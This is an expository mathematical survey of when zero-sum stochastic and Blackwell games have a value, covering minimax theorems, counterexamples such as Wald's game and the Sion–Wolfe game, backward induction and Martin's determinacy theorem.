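# When Two-Player and Coalition Stochastic Games Have a Value: Finite Branching, Determinacy and the Exchange of Supremum and Infimum

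## Stochastic games and the two orders of supremum and infimum

A stochastic game models a contest that moves from state to state, where the players' choices and chance together decide which state comes next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. As *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) recounts, his games had two opponents, finitely many states and actions, and discounted payoffs (a reward counts for less the later it arrives), and he proved that every such game has a value. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved this in 1981 for finite games with long-run payoffs and no discounting. Economists and evolutionary biologists use stochastic games, as do computer scientists designing systems to behave correctly whatever their environment does.

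In a zero-sum game, one side, the Maximizer, wants a high payoff, and the other, the Minimizer, wants a low one. Either side may be a coalition, in which case it matters whether its members can share their coin flips. The game has a value when the most that the Maximizer can guarantee equals the least to which the Minimizer can hold the payoff. Both numbers come from taking a supremum and an infimum, but in opposite orders. The supremum of a set of numbers is its least upper bound, which the set may approach without containing. For example, 1 is the supremum of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The infimum is the greatest lower bound.

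### States, moves and plays

The simplest version is the turn-based game. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games*, start from a countable set of states, meaning that the states can be listed as a finite or infinite sequence $s_1, s_2, \ldots$. Each state belongs to the Maximizer, to the Minimizer or to chance. Arrows lead from each state to its possible successors, and every state has at least one. The player who owns the current state picks the successor, and in a chance state the successor is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. A play is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. Both players see the whole history. If the Minimizer owns no states, the game is a Markov decision process, a one-player game against chance. If neither player owns any, it is a Markov chain.

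A game is finitely branching if every state has only finitely many successors, though the game itself may have infinitely many states. For example, a gambler wins one coin with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4 each round until the money is gone. The state is the gambler's fortune, which can be any whole number, but each state has at most two successors. From a fortune of $n$ the probability of ruin is $(2/3)^n$, which is always positive but approaches 0 as $n$ grows. Kiefer and colleagues use this kind of chain as a warning, because many proofs about finite games rely on a smallest nonzero value, which this chain lacks. A game is infinitely branching if, for example, the Minimizer can move from one state to any of the states numbered 1, 2, 3, ….

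In a simultaneous-move (or "concurrent") game, both sides act in every round. In *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022), the Maximizer has a set of actions $A(s)$ in state $s$ and the Minimizer has a set $B(s)$. Each side picks an action without seeing the other's choice, the pair $(a,b)$ determines a distribution $p(s,a,b)$ over next states, and then both learn what happened. A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one side has a real choice in each state.

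When players move simultaneously, having finitely many actions is different from having finitely many successors. Even if each player has only two actions, a random move can lead to infinitely many next states. Conversely, infinitely many actions may all lead to the same two states, in a way that depends on the pair of actions chosen. In a turn-based game, the two conditions are equivalent at the players' own states, because choosing an action there means choosing a successor.

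A Blackwell game, as defined in *Blackwell Games* (Vervoort, 1996), has two finite sets of moves, $X$ and $Y$, and no states. In each round the players simultaneously pick one move each and then see both picks. The payoff depends on the entire infinite sequence of pairs.

### Strategies and the probabilities they produce

Vervoort quotes David Blackwell's illustration of a strategy. You are due to play a game of chess but cannot attend, so you send a deputy who follows instructions exactly but cannot make decisions. Your instructions must cover every position where the deputy might have to move. A pure strategy is a complete set of such instructions. It assigns one move to every history after which the player must move. A randomised strategy instead assigns a probability distribution over moves to each such history. A strategy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state.

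A player can also randomise by drawing a whole pure strategy at random before the game and then following it. Game theorists usually call this kind of strategy "mixed" and the round-by-round kind "behavioural", though usage varies (Vervoort's "mixed" is round-by-round). The choice rarely matters in games where every player sees everything. By Kuhn's theorem, which *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) states for games whose players can observe the actions and tell the rounds apart, the two kinds are equally powerful. This equivalence requires unlimited memory, and *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (2022) describes how the variants differ when strategies have only finite memory.

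Fix a starting state $s_0$, a Maximizer strategy $\sigma$ and a Minimizer strategy $\pi$. Nothing is now left to decide, and the game is a random process. In a turn-based game the probability that the play begins with $s_0 s_1 \cdots s_n$ is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \tau(s_0 \cdots s_i)(s_{i+1}),$$

where $\tau$ stands for $\sigma$, $\pi$ or the chance distribution according to who owns $s_i$. With simultaneous moves each round contributes three factors, namely the probability of the Maximizer's action, that of the Minimizer's action, and that of the next state given both. The first two multiply because the sides draw independently.

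These products give probabilities to beginnings of plays. If the game is a fair coin tossed forever, every infinite sequence has probability zero, so the probabilities of individual plays carry no information. But the set of all sequences that share a given beginning of $n$ tosses, called a cylinder, has probability $2^{-n}$. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, exactly one probability measure agrees with the products on the cylinders and is defined on all sets built from cylinders by countable unions and complements. We write $P_{s_0,\sigma,\pi}$ for this measure.

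### Objectives, Borel sets and payoffs

An objective is the set of plays that the Maximizer wants to occur. Most of the theory's examples are defined by a set $T$ of target states. The reachability objective contains the plays that visit $T$, and the safety objective contains those that never do. The Büchi objective contains the plays that visit $T$ infinitely often, and its complement is the co-Büchi objective. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) also studies the transience objective, which contains the plays that visit no state infinitely often. Such plays exist only if there are infinitely many states.

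All of these are Borel sets. We get the Borel sets by starting with events that are decided after finitely many steps and repeatedly taking countable unions and complements. They form levels according to how many rounds of these operations an event needs.

| Level | Example | A play belongs if |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed | Reach $T$ within ten steps | one of the first ten steps leads into $T$ |
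| Open | Reachability | some step is in $T$ |
| Closed | Safety | no step is in $T$ |
| $G_\delta$ (countable intersection of open sets) | Büchi | after every step there is a later one in $T$ |
| $F_\sigma$ (countable union of closed sets) | Co-Büchi | after some step there is none in $T$ |
| $F_{\sigma\delta}$ (countable intersection of $F_\sigma$ sets) | Transience | for every state, the play eventually stops visiting it |
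| $G_{\delta\sigma}$ (countable union of $G_\delta$ sets) | Failure of transience | some state keeps coming back |

Vervoort describes two of these levels in terms of histories. For any set $H$ of histories, the plays that pass through at least one member of $H$ form an open set, and every open set has this form. The plays that pass through infinitely many members of $H$ form a $G_\delta$ set, and every $G_\delta$ set has this form. The levels continue without end beyond the table, and the objectives people write down nearly always fall among them. Gimbert (2011), in *Stochastic Games*, lists under "exotic games" the objective that the play eventually repeats a fixed pattern forever, but even this objective is only $F_\sigma$.

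More generally, a payoff function $f$ assigns a number to every play, and the sides care about its expected value $E_{s_0,\sigma,\pi}(f)$. An objective is the case where $f$ is 1 on the wanted plays and 0 on the rest, so the expectation is the probability of the objective. The payoff is usually assumed to be Borel measurable, meaning that for every threshold the plays with payoff above the threshold form a Borel set. It is also usually assumed to be bounded, since unbounded payoffs may have no well-defined expectation. A bounded payoff can always be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and replacing $f$ by $af+c$ with $a \ge 0$ changes every guarantee either side can make from $v$ to $av+c$.

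### Two orders of commitment

For a start state $s$ and a payoff $f$, the lower value and the upper value are

$$\underline{v}(s) = \sup_\sigma \inf_\pi E_{s,\sigma,\pi}(f), \qquad \overline{v}(s) = \inf_\pi \sup_\sigma E_{s,\sigma,\pi}(f).$$

One reads such a formula from the outside in. In the lower value, the Maximizer commits first to a strategy $\sigma$, choosing as well as possible given that the Minimizer will see $\sigma$ and pick the most damaging reply. In the upper value, the Minimizer commits first and the Maximizer replies. Gimbert labels the two cases "Max chooses first" and "Min chooses first".

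The replying side learns the strategy in advance, but not the results of its coin tosses. If it knew those in advance too, randomising would be pointless. For example, if $\sigma$ prescribes a fair coin toss in round seven, the Minimizer knows the odds beforehand but finds out how the coin landed only when the Maximizer's move becomes visible.

Replying cannot be worse than committing, so the lower value never exceeds the upper value. The proof takes two lines. For any strategies $\sigma'$ and $\pi'$,

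$$\inf_\pi E_{s,\sigma',\pi}(f) \;\le\; E_{s,\sigma',\pi'}(f) \;\le\; \sup_\sigma E_{s,\sigma,\pi'}(f).$$

Since the left end does not involve $\pi'$ and the right end does not involve $\sigma'$, we can take the supremum over $\sigma'$ on the left and the infimum over $\pi'$ on the right, which gives $\underline{v}(s) \le \overline{v}(s)$. This argument holds for any function of two variables. The hard part is the reverse inequality, which can fail. The difference $\overline{v}(s) - \underline{v}(s)$ is called the duality gap.

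### Matching pennies

The standard example of a gap is a one-round game in which each side secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The payoff is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ.

Suppose first that both sides must use pure strategies. If the Maximizer commits first, the Minimizer picks the opposite side of the coin, so the lower value is 0. If the Minimizer commits first, the Maximizer copies the choice, so the upper value is 1. This is the largest gap the payoffs allow. The lower and upper values are also the values of the turn-based games in which the Maximizer and the Minimizer, respectively, show their coin first.

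Now suppose the Maximizer shows heads with probability $p$ and the Minimizer with probability $q$. The expected payoff is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If the Minimizer knows $p$, replying with heads yields $p$, replying with tails yields $1-p$, and mixing yields something in between. The Maximizer's guarantee is therefore the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. Similarly, a Minimizer who commits to $q$ concedes the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which is smallest at $q = 1/2$. The lower and upper values are therefore both $1/2$. Only the player who commits gains from randomising, because the player who replies always has a pure reply at least as good as any mixture.

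The fair coin comes from the symmetry of the game. Gimbert works through an asymmetric game in which the Maximizer picks a row and the Minimizer a column, with payoffs 2 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. Pure strategies again leave a gap from 0 to 1. If the Maximizer plays the top row with probability 1/4, the expected payoff is 1/2 against either column. The Minimizer can also keep the expected payoff at 1/2 against either row by playing each column with probability 1/2, so the value is again 1/2.

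### What having a value does and does not give

When the lower and upper values from a state are equal, that number is the value of the game from that state, and the game is determined. In many papers, such a game is called "weakly determined" to distinguish this from the stronger requirement that one side can win outright at a given threshold. For $\varepsilon > 0$, a Maximizer strategy is epsilon-optimal if it secures at least the value minus $\varepsilon$ against every reply, and a Minimizer strategy is epsilon-optimal if it concedes at most the value plus $\varepsilon$. A strategy that satisfies this with $\varepsilon = 0$ is optimal.

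If a game has a value $v$, both sides have $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies for every $\varepsilon > 0$. By the definitions of supremum and infimum, one side always has a strategy that guarantees a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the lower value, and the other has one that guarantees a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the upper value. Here both values equal $v$, so if both sides play such strategies, the expected payoff lies between $v - \varepsilon$ and $v + \varepsilon$. If the lower and upper values differ, each side still has its near-best guarantee, but the two guarantees can be as far apart as 0 and 1, as in matching pennies with pure strategies, and then they restrict the payoff very little.

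A game can have a value even if a player has no optimal strategy. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2022), in *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games*, discuss a tiny game with value 1 in which the Maximizer can secure any winning probability below 1 but not 1 itself. The existence of a value also doesn't determine how much memory a good strategy needs. For Büchi objectives with simultaneous moves, Kiefer and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that a count of the rounds plus one extra bit is enough for an epsilon-optimal Maximizer strategy, provided the Minimizer has finitely many actions in each state. They also proved that in some finite games neither the count alone nor finite memory alone is enough. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, construct finite games without chance moves in which the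 number of memory modes an optimal strategy needs grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Knowing that the two orders are equal also does not give a way to compute the value. If the game must stop by a fixed round, one can work backwards from the end, taking the best option for the player at each player's turn and the average at each chance move. Gimbert illustrates this with a one-player game of up to three coin tosses, where the player may stop after any toss. The player wins one euro per head if heads lead, loses one euro per tail if tails lead, and wins one euro if there is a tie. Working backwards gives an expected gain of 0.625 euros. A game with cycles has no last round to start from. In a finite turn-based reachability game, the values still satisfy the equations that backward reasoning suggests, but other numbers may satisfy them too. For example, a state outside the target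 whose only successor is itself gives the equation $v = v$, which every number solves, although the true value is 0.

The problem is even harder when players move simultaneously. In *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games*, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008) noted that earlier methods approximated the value of such games from one side only, with no known rate of convergence, so users could not tell how close an estimate was. Their algorithm produces a sequence of strategies for the safety player whose guarantees increase towards the value. Running it alongside an older method that approximates the value from above gives lower and upper bounds that approach each other.

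## Why the exchange holds in a single round with finitely many moves

In matching pennies, randomising closes the gap between the lower and upper values. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every one-round game with finitely many moves has a value when both sides randomise. According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Émile Borel had suspected that some games do not.

Suppose the Maximizer has $m$ moves, the Minimizer has $n$ moves, and $a_{ij}$ is the payoff when they play moves $i$ and $j$. These payoffs form a matrix $A$. A mixed strategy for the Maximizer is a list $x$ of $m$ probabilities that add up to 1, and one for the Minimizer is a similar list $y$ of length $n$. The expected payoff is $x^{T}Ay = \sum_{i,j} x_i a_{ij} y_j$. Von Neumann's theorem is that

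$$\max_x \min_y x^{T}Ay = \min_y \max_x x^{T}Ay.$$

The formula uses a maximum and a minimum instead of the general definition's supremum and infimum because both sides have optimal strategies here.

### A proof by separating two sets

Each Maximizer mixture $x$ has $n$ expected payoffs, one against each of the Minimizer's $n$ moves. These payoffs are the coordinates of a point $c(x)$ in $n$-dimensional space, and $C$ is the set of all such points. A Minimizer who knows $x$ picks a move that gives the smallest coordinate of $c(x)$. The lower value is therefore the largest number $v$ such that some point of $C$ has every coordinate at least $v$.

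Let $O$ be the set of points whose coordinates are all greater than $v$. No point of $C$ lies in $O$, since the corresponding mixture would guarantee more than $v$. Both sets are convex, meaning that they contain the whole segment between any two of their points. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface runs between them. In other words, there are weights $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, not all zero, and a number $\alpha$ such that

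$$y \cdot c \le \alpha \le y \cdot z \quad \text{for all } c \in C,\ z \in O.$$

No weight can be negative, because the coordinates of $z$ can grow without limit and a negative weight would eventually make $y \cdot z$ less than $\alpha$. We can therefore rescale the weights to add up to 1, which makes $y$ a mixed strategy for the Minimizer. $O$ contains points arbitrarily close to $(v, \ldots, v)$, where $y \cdot z$ equals $v$, so $\alpha \le v$. Hence $x^{T}Ay = y \cdot c(x) \le v$ for every $x$. The Minimizer can keep the payoff at or below $v$ by playing $y$, so the upper value is at most the lower value, and the two are equal.

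In matching pennies, $C$ is the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $v$ is 1/2. The line on which the coordinates sum to 1 separates $C$ from $O$, and its equal weights correspond to the Minimizer tossing a fair coin. If the Maximizer cannot mix, $C$ shrinks to the two endpoints and $v$ drops to 0. $O$ then contains every point with two positive coordinates, including the midpoint of the endpoints, so no line can separate the sets.

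Mixing makes $C$ convex because, by linearity, the payoff list of a half-and-half mixture of two strategies is the midpoint of their lists. This step fails if the set of strategies is not convex, as can happen for a team whose members randomise separately. Linearity also makes $y \cdot c$ the expected payoff when the Minimizer mixes with weights $y$. Because the Maximizer has finitely many moves, $C$ is closed and bounded, so the best guarantee is attained. The Minimizer's finitely many moves matter much more, because they keep the space finite-dimensional.

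Other proofs avoid geometry. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem* (2024) uses only Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a way of solving linear inequalities by removing one variable at a time.

### One side with infinitely many moves

Abraham Wald proved in 1945 that the game still has a value when the Maximizer has infinitely many moves, provided the Minimizer has $n$ moves and the payoffs are bounded. The proof above needs only one change, which is to make $v$ a supremum. If the Maximizer uses mixtures of finitely many moves, $C$ is still a convex set in $n$-dimensional space, but it may lack some of its boundary points. The Minimizer still has an optimal strategy, but the Maximizer may have only epsilon-optimal ones. For example, if the Maximizer names a number $k$ and receives $1 - 1/k$ whatever the Minimizer does, the value is 1 and no move attains it.

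The Maximizer never needs to mix more than $n$ moves. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of $C$ is a mixture of at most $n+1$ points, each given by a single move. If a point needs all $n+1$, the Maximizer can raise all its coordinates together until it reaches a face of the simplex spanned by those $n+1$ points, and a face has only $n$ corners. *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions* (Mertens, 1983) builds on this use of Carathéodory's theorem.

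This case is common in statistics. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) considers a statistician who mixes $I$ decision rules against an unknown parameter with infinitely many possible values, where the expected loss is between 0 and $M$. Its algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best mixture in $2M^2 \ln(I)/\varepsilon^2$ steps, rounded up. It also gives a nearly worst-case mixture of at most that many parameter values. With 10 rules, $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 461. Carathéodory's theorem shows that 10 values are enough, but not how to find them.

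### Wald's game: both sides infinite

Wald also found a game with no value in which both sides have infinitely many moves. Each side names a positive whole number, and the larger number wins. We let the Maximizer win ties, as Holzman (2023) does in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*. The payoff is 1 if the Maximizer wins and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the Maximizer names $s$ with probability $2^{-s}$. A Minimizer who knows this can name 11, and the Maximizer then wins with probability $2^{-10}$. A large enough number works against any mixture $p_1, p_2, \ldots$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the tail $p_t + p_{t+1} + \cdots$ approaches 0 as $t$ grows, so for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the Minimizer can name a $t$ that leaves the Maximizer a winning probability below $\varepsilon$. The lower value is therefore 0. By the same argument, a Maximizer who knows the Minimizer's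 mixture can win with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, so the upper value is 1, and the gap is as wide as it was without randomising.

The separation proof fails here because the payoff lists in $C$ are now infinitely long. Separating weights still exist, but they need not be a list of probabilities. In Wald's game, each list tends to 0, and the weights that separate $C$ from $O$ give no weight to any finite part of a list and depend only on its limit. A strategy with these weights would have to name a number larger than any given number, which no ordinary mixture can do.

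Capping the numbers at a large $N$ doesn't approximate the infinite game, because the capped game's value depends on who wins ties. If the Maximizer wins ties, naming $N$ guarantees a win, so the value is 1. The value is 0 if the Minimizer wins ties instead. This is true for every $N$, even though the tie rule makes no difference in the infinite game.

For games that one side wins and the other loses, Wald's game is in a sense the only obstacle to having a value. Holzman proved that the games formed by restricting each side of such a game to a subset of its moves all have a value if and only if none of them is a copy of Wald's game. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, had proved this under an extra condition on the complexity of the payoff matrix.

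### Compact sets of moves

Wald's game gains a value if both sides may also name $\infty$, which beats every number. That value depends entirely on the payoff chosen for the case where both name it. If this payoff is $c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, the Maximizer gets at least $c$ by naming $\infty$, and the Minimizer concedes at most $c$ by doing the same, so the game has value $c$.

Adding $\infty$ makes the set of moves compact. A set is compact if, whenever a family of open sets covers it, finitely many of them cover it. For example, $[0,1]$ is compact, but $[0,1)$ and the set of whole numbers are not. Compactness reduces many questions about infinite sets to finite ones.

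Jean Ville's theorem of 1938 extends the exchange, in mixed strategies, to games where both players choose numbers in $[0,1]$ and the payoff is continuous. Because the square $[0,1]^2$ is compact, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a finite grid fine enough that rounding either player's move to the nearest grid point changes the payoff by less than $\varepsilon$. The game on this grid has a value by von Neumann's theorem, and the lower and upper values of the original game are both within $\varepsilon$ of it. Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, the lower and upper values are equal.

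Later theorems allow the payoff to jump. A function is upper semicontinuous if it can jump up at a point but not down, so that its value there is at least as high as the limit of its values along any approach. It is lower semicontinuous if it can jump down but not up. Irving Glicksberg extended Ville's theorem to general compact sets in 1952. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a theorem for games without randomising, and Mertens later proved a version for mixed strategies. In the exact hypotheses below, "Hausdorff" is a mild technical condition that every set of real numbers satisfies.

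| Theorem | Sets of moves | Payoff | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glicksberg | Both compact and Hausdorff | Bounded, and upper semicontinuous in the pair of moves (or lower semicontinuous in the pair) | Mixed |
| Sion | Both convex subsets of linear topological spaces, at least one of them compact | Upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in the Maximizer's move for each fixed Minimizer move, and lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in the Minimizer's move for each fixed Maximizer move | Pure |
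| Mertens | Both compact and Hausdorff | Upper semicontinuous in the Maximizer's move and lower semicontinuous in the Minimizer's, with the other side's move fixed, and bounded from above or from below | Mixed, with epsilon-optimal strategies that use finitely many moves |

A payoff is quasi-concave in the Maximizer's move if, for every number $c$, the Maximizer's moves that yield at least $c$ form a convex set. It is quasi-convex in the Minimizer's move if, for every $c$, the Minimizer's moves that yield at most $c$ form a convex set. Expected payoffs satisfy both conditions because they are linear in each side's mixture. The set of mixtures over a compact set is also compact in a suitable sense, and *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) combines this fact with Sion's theorem.

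Sion's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a number $c$ lies strictly between the lower and upper values. By compactness, there is a finite set of moves for each side such that the two values are still on opposite sides of $c$. Sion removes unnecessary moves until both sets are minimal, then applies a topological lemma to the simplices they span. This produces a Maximizer choice $\mu_0$ that yields less than $c$ against everything in the Minimizer's simplex, and a Minimizer choice $\nu_0$ that gives up more than $c$ against everything in the Maximizer's. The payoff of the pair $(\mu_0, \nu_0)$ would then be both below and above $c$, which is impossible.

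Sion also gives an example in which a single point prevents the game from having a value. Each player chooses a number in $[0,1]$ without randomising. The payoff is 0 if the Maximizer's number is below 1/2 and the Minimizer's is 0, or if the Maximizer's is at least 1/2 and the Minimizer's is 1. Otherwise it is 1. A player who knows the other's number can always win, so the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. The only condition that fails is upper semicontinuity, and it fails only when the Maximizer plays 1/2 and the Minimizer plays 1. If we change the payoff at that point from 0 to 1, the Maximizer can guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing 1/2.

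The exchange also depends on which mixed strategies the players may use. Mertens credits Harold Kuhn with a game in which the Maximizer picks a number $x$ in $[0,1]$ and the Minimizer picks a continuous function $\varphi$ from $[0,1]$ to itself with average 1/2. The payoff is $\varphi(x)$. The Maximizer can get an expected payoff of 1/2 by drawing $x$ uniformly, and the Minimizer can hold the payoff to 1/2 by picking the constant function 1/2. But if the Maximizer may randomize over only finitely many numbers, the Minimizer can pick a function that is zero at all of them, and the lower value falls to 0. The Minimizer's set of functions is not compact, so Mertens's theorem does not apply.

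### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game with compact sets of moves and no value. The Maximizer picks $x$ and the Minimizer picks $y$, both in $[0,1]$. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, write the payoff as

$$K(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < x \text{ or } y > x + \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } y = x \text{ or } y = x + \tfrac12, \\ -1 & \text{if } x < y < x + \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

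The lower value is 1/3. The Maximizer can guarantee it by playing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. To see that no mixture guarantees more, let $w$ be the probability that the Maximizer plays below 1/2. If $w \le 1/3$, the Minimizer replies with 1, and the payoff is at most $w$. If $w > 1/3$, the Minimizer replies with a number just below 1/2. That number beats nearly all the Maximizer's moves below 1/2 and loses to the rest, so the payoff is close to $1 - 2w$, which is less than 1/3.

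The upper value is 3/7. The Minimizer can hold the payoff to this by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. For any other mixture, let $a$ be the probability that the Minimizer plays below 1/2 and $d$ the probability that the Minimizer plays exactly 1. If $d \le 4/7$, the Maximizer can reply with 1 and get $1 - d$, which is at least 3/7. If $d > 4/7$ and $a \le 1/7$, the Maximizer can reply with 0 and get at least $d - a$, which is more than 3/7. In the remaining case, the Maximizer can reply just below 1/2 and get nearly $2a + 2d - 1$, which is also more than 3/7. The gap between the upper and lower values is 2/21.

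The payoff does not satisfy the semicontinuity hypothesis of Glicksberg's theorem. It is 0 on the lines $y = x$ and $y = x + 1/2$, but 1 on one side of each line and −1 on the other. Raising the payoff on both lines to 1 makes it upper semicontinuous, and lowering it to −1 makes it lower semicontinuous. In either case the theorem applies and the game has a value.

Aspect and Ewerhart show that the value on a fine grid is not a reliable guide to this game, though it is when payoffs are continuous. When both players must choose multiples of $1/n$, the value is 2/5 for every even $n$ from 4 up and 3/7 for every odd $n$ from 5 up. When $n$ is odd, the line $y = x + 1/2$ misses the grid, and moving it down by only half a grid step raises the value to 1/2, above the original game's upper value. When $n$ is even, the Maximizer's optimal strategy puts probability 1/5 on the last grid point before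 1/2. No ordinary mixture on $[0,1]$ can place that probability below 1/2 yet within every positive distance of it.

Finitely additive probabilities satisfy the usual addition rule for two disjoint events but not for infinitely many. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proved that with such strategies every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another move. However, these strategies do not restore the exchange of supremum and infimum. In Wald's game, suppose each player uses a probability that gives every finite set of numbers weight zero. Averaging over the Minimizer's number first gives 0, because it almost surely exceeds any fixed number $s$ chosen by the Maximizer. Averaging over the Maximizer's number first gives 1. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (Capraro, 2011) notes that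 the value depends on the order of integration, and that the player whose number is averaged first has the advantage.

### Finitely many rounds

Suppose the game lasts $N$ rounds and each side has finitely many moves in every round. The play that remains after a history $h$ is also a game, which Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2022), in *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games*, call the subgame at $h$. We find its value $V(h)$ by working backwards, as in a turn-based game, but with a matrix to solve in each round. After the last round, $V(h)$ is the payoff. At an earlier history, $V(h)$ is the value of the matrix whose entry for moves $a$ and $b$ is the value of the subgame that follows them. If chance also moves, the entry is the average of the subgame values over its outcomes. Chance may have infinitely many outcomes as long as the payoffs are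 bounded, since the matrix is still finite.

To guarantee the value of the whole game, the Maximizer plays an optimal mixture for the matrix at each history. Whatever the Minimizer does, the expected value of the next subgame is then at least the value of the current one. If $h_k$ is the history after $k$ rounds, this gives

$$E[f] = E[V(h_N)] \ge E[V(h_{N-1})] \ge \cdots \ge V(h_0).$$

The Minimizer's optimal mixtures give the same chain with the inequalities reversed, so $V(h_0)$ is the value of the game. The proof exchanges the maximum and minimum once in each round, starting from the last.

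For example, suppose each side shows heads or tails in each of two rounds. The second round pays only if the coins match, and the amounts depend on the first round:

| First round | Second-round payoff for two heads | Second-round payoff for two tails | Probability of heads for each side | Value of second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 6 | 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| One of each | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
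| Two tails | 4 | 12 | 3/4 | 3 |

After two heads, a Maximizer who shows heads with probability 1/3 expects $6 \times 1/3 = 2$ if the Minimizer shows heads and $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ if the Minimizer shows tails. The other rows work the same way. The first round therefore has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the Maximizer shows heads with probability 2/3, the expected payoff is 5/3 whether the Minimizer shows heads or tails. The Minimizer can keep it to at most 5/3 with the same mixture, so the game has value 5/3.

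Working backwards needs only one two-by-two matrix per history. One could instead apply von Neumann's theorem once to the whole game, but that requires listing every pure strategy. A pure strategy specifies a move at each of five histories (one before the first round and four after it), so each side has $2^5 = 32$ of them. With a third round, there are 21 histories and 2,097,152 strategies for each side.

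A turn-based round is simpler, because only one side moves. If the Maximizer has to show the first coin openly, the game is worth the better of the two row minima, which is 1. If the Minimizer has to show it first, the game is worth the smaller of the two column maxima, which is 2. Neither calculation needs mixing or a minimax theorem. The side that replies sees the move and can prepare a separate reply to each one. In symbols, if $g$ ranges over all rules that assign a reply to each move $a$, then

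$$\inf_g \sup_a F(a, g(a)) = \sup_a \inf_b F(a,b)$$

for any bounded $F$. To prove this, for each $a$ choose a reply $g(a)$ that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the infimum.

When the players move in turn, the game has a value even if they have infinitely many moves to choose from. In Wald's game, the value is 0 if the Maximizer names a number first and the Minimizer sees it before answering, and 1 if the Minimizer goes first. A best move may not exist, but a player can choose a move within $\varepsilon/N$ of the supremum or infimum in each round and lose at most $\varepsilon$ over $N$ rounds. If play never ends, games with simultaneous moves require Martin's theorem instead.

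## Martin's theorem for infinite games with simultaneous moves

Working backwards needs a last round, and a game that never ends has none. Martin (1998), in *The determinacy of Blackwell games*, proved that such games have a value all the same. Let $f$ be a bounded Borel measurable payoff in a Blackwell game with finite sets of moves $X$ and $Y$. The theorem says that

$$\sup_\sigma \inf_\pi E_{\sigma,\pi}(f) = \inf_\pi \sup_\sigma E_{\sigma,\pi}(f),$$

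where $\sigma$ and $\pi$ range over all randomised strategies. The payoff may depend on the whole play in any Borel way. It need not be continuous or semicontinuous, and late rounds may matter as much as early ones.

Shmaya (2009), in *The Determinacy of Infinite Games with Eventual Perfect Monitoring*, mentions a use for this generality. An inspector tests whether a weather forecaster knows the probability of rain each day, using the infinite record of forecasts and weather. Suppose that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very likely pass, whatever those probabilities are. Then the game between forecaster and weather has a high upper value, because the forecaster chooses a strategy after the weather's is fixed. By Martin's theorem the lower value is just as high, so a single randomised forecasting strategy very likely passes against any weather, and a forecaster who doesn't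 know the probabilities can use it. Shmaya proved in 2008 that every test based on next-day forecasts has this weakness.

### From open sets to countable unions of G-delta sets

David Blackwell introduced these games in 1969, proved that they have a value when the objective is open or $G_\delta$, and conjectured the same for every Borel payoff. Progress was slow for almost thirty years. Michael Orkin extended the result to a slightly wider class of objectives in 1972, and Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth extended it in another direction in the early 1990s.

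Minimax theorems for one-round games are enough to show that infinite games with open or closed objectives have a value, because a pure strategy for the infinite game can be treated as a single move. If $X$ and $Y$ are finite, the set of these moves is compact, since a pure strategy makes one choice from a finite set at each of countably many histories. If the objective is closed, the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the pair of pure strategies, so a minimax theorem such as Glicksberg's gives a value in mixtures of pure strategies. Kuhn's theorem converts these mixtures into strategies that randomise round by round. Shmaya gives this proof for closed objectives, and the open case follows by exchanging the roles of the two sides.

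This method fails even for the objective of matching coins infinitely often. However many rounds of a play we fix, some continuations match infinitely often and others never match again. The payoff therefore takes both of its values arbitrarily close to every play, so it is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous.

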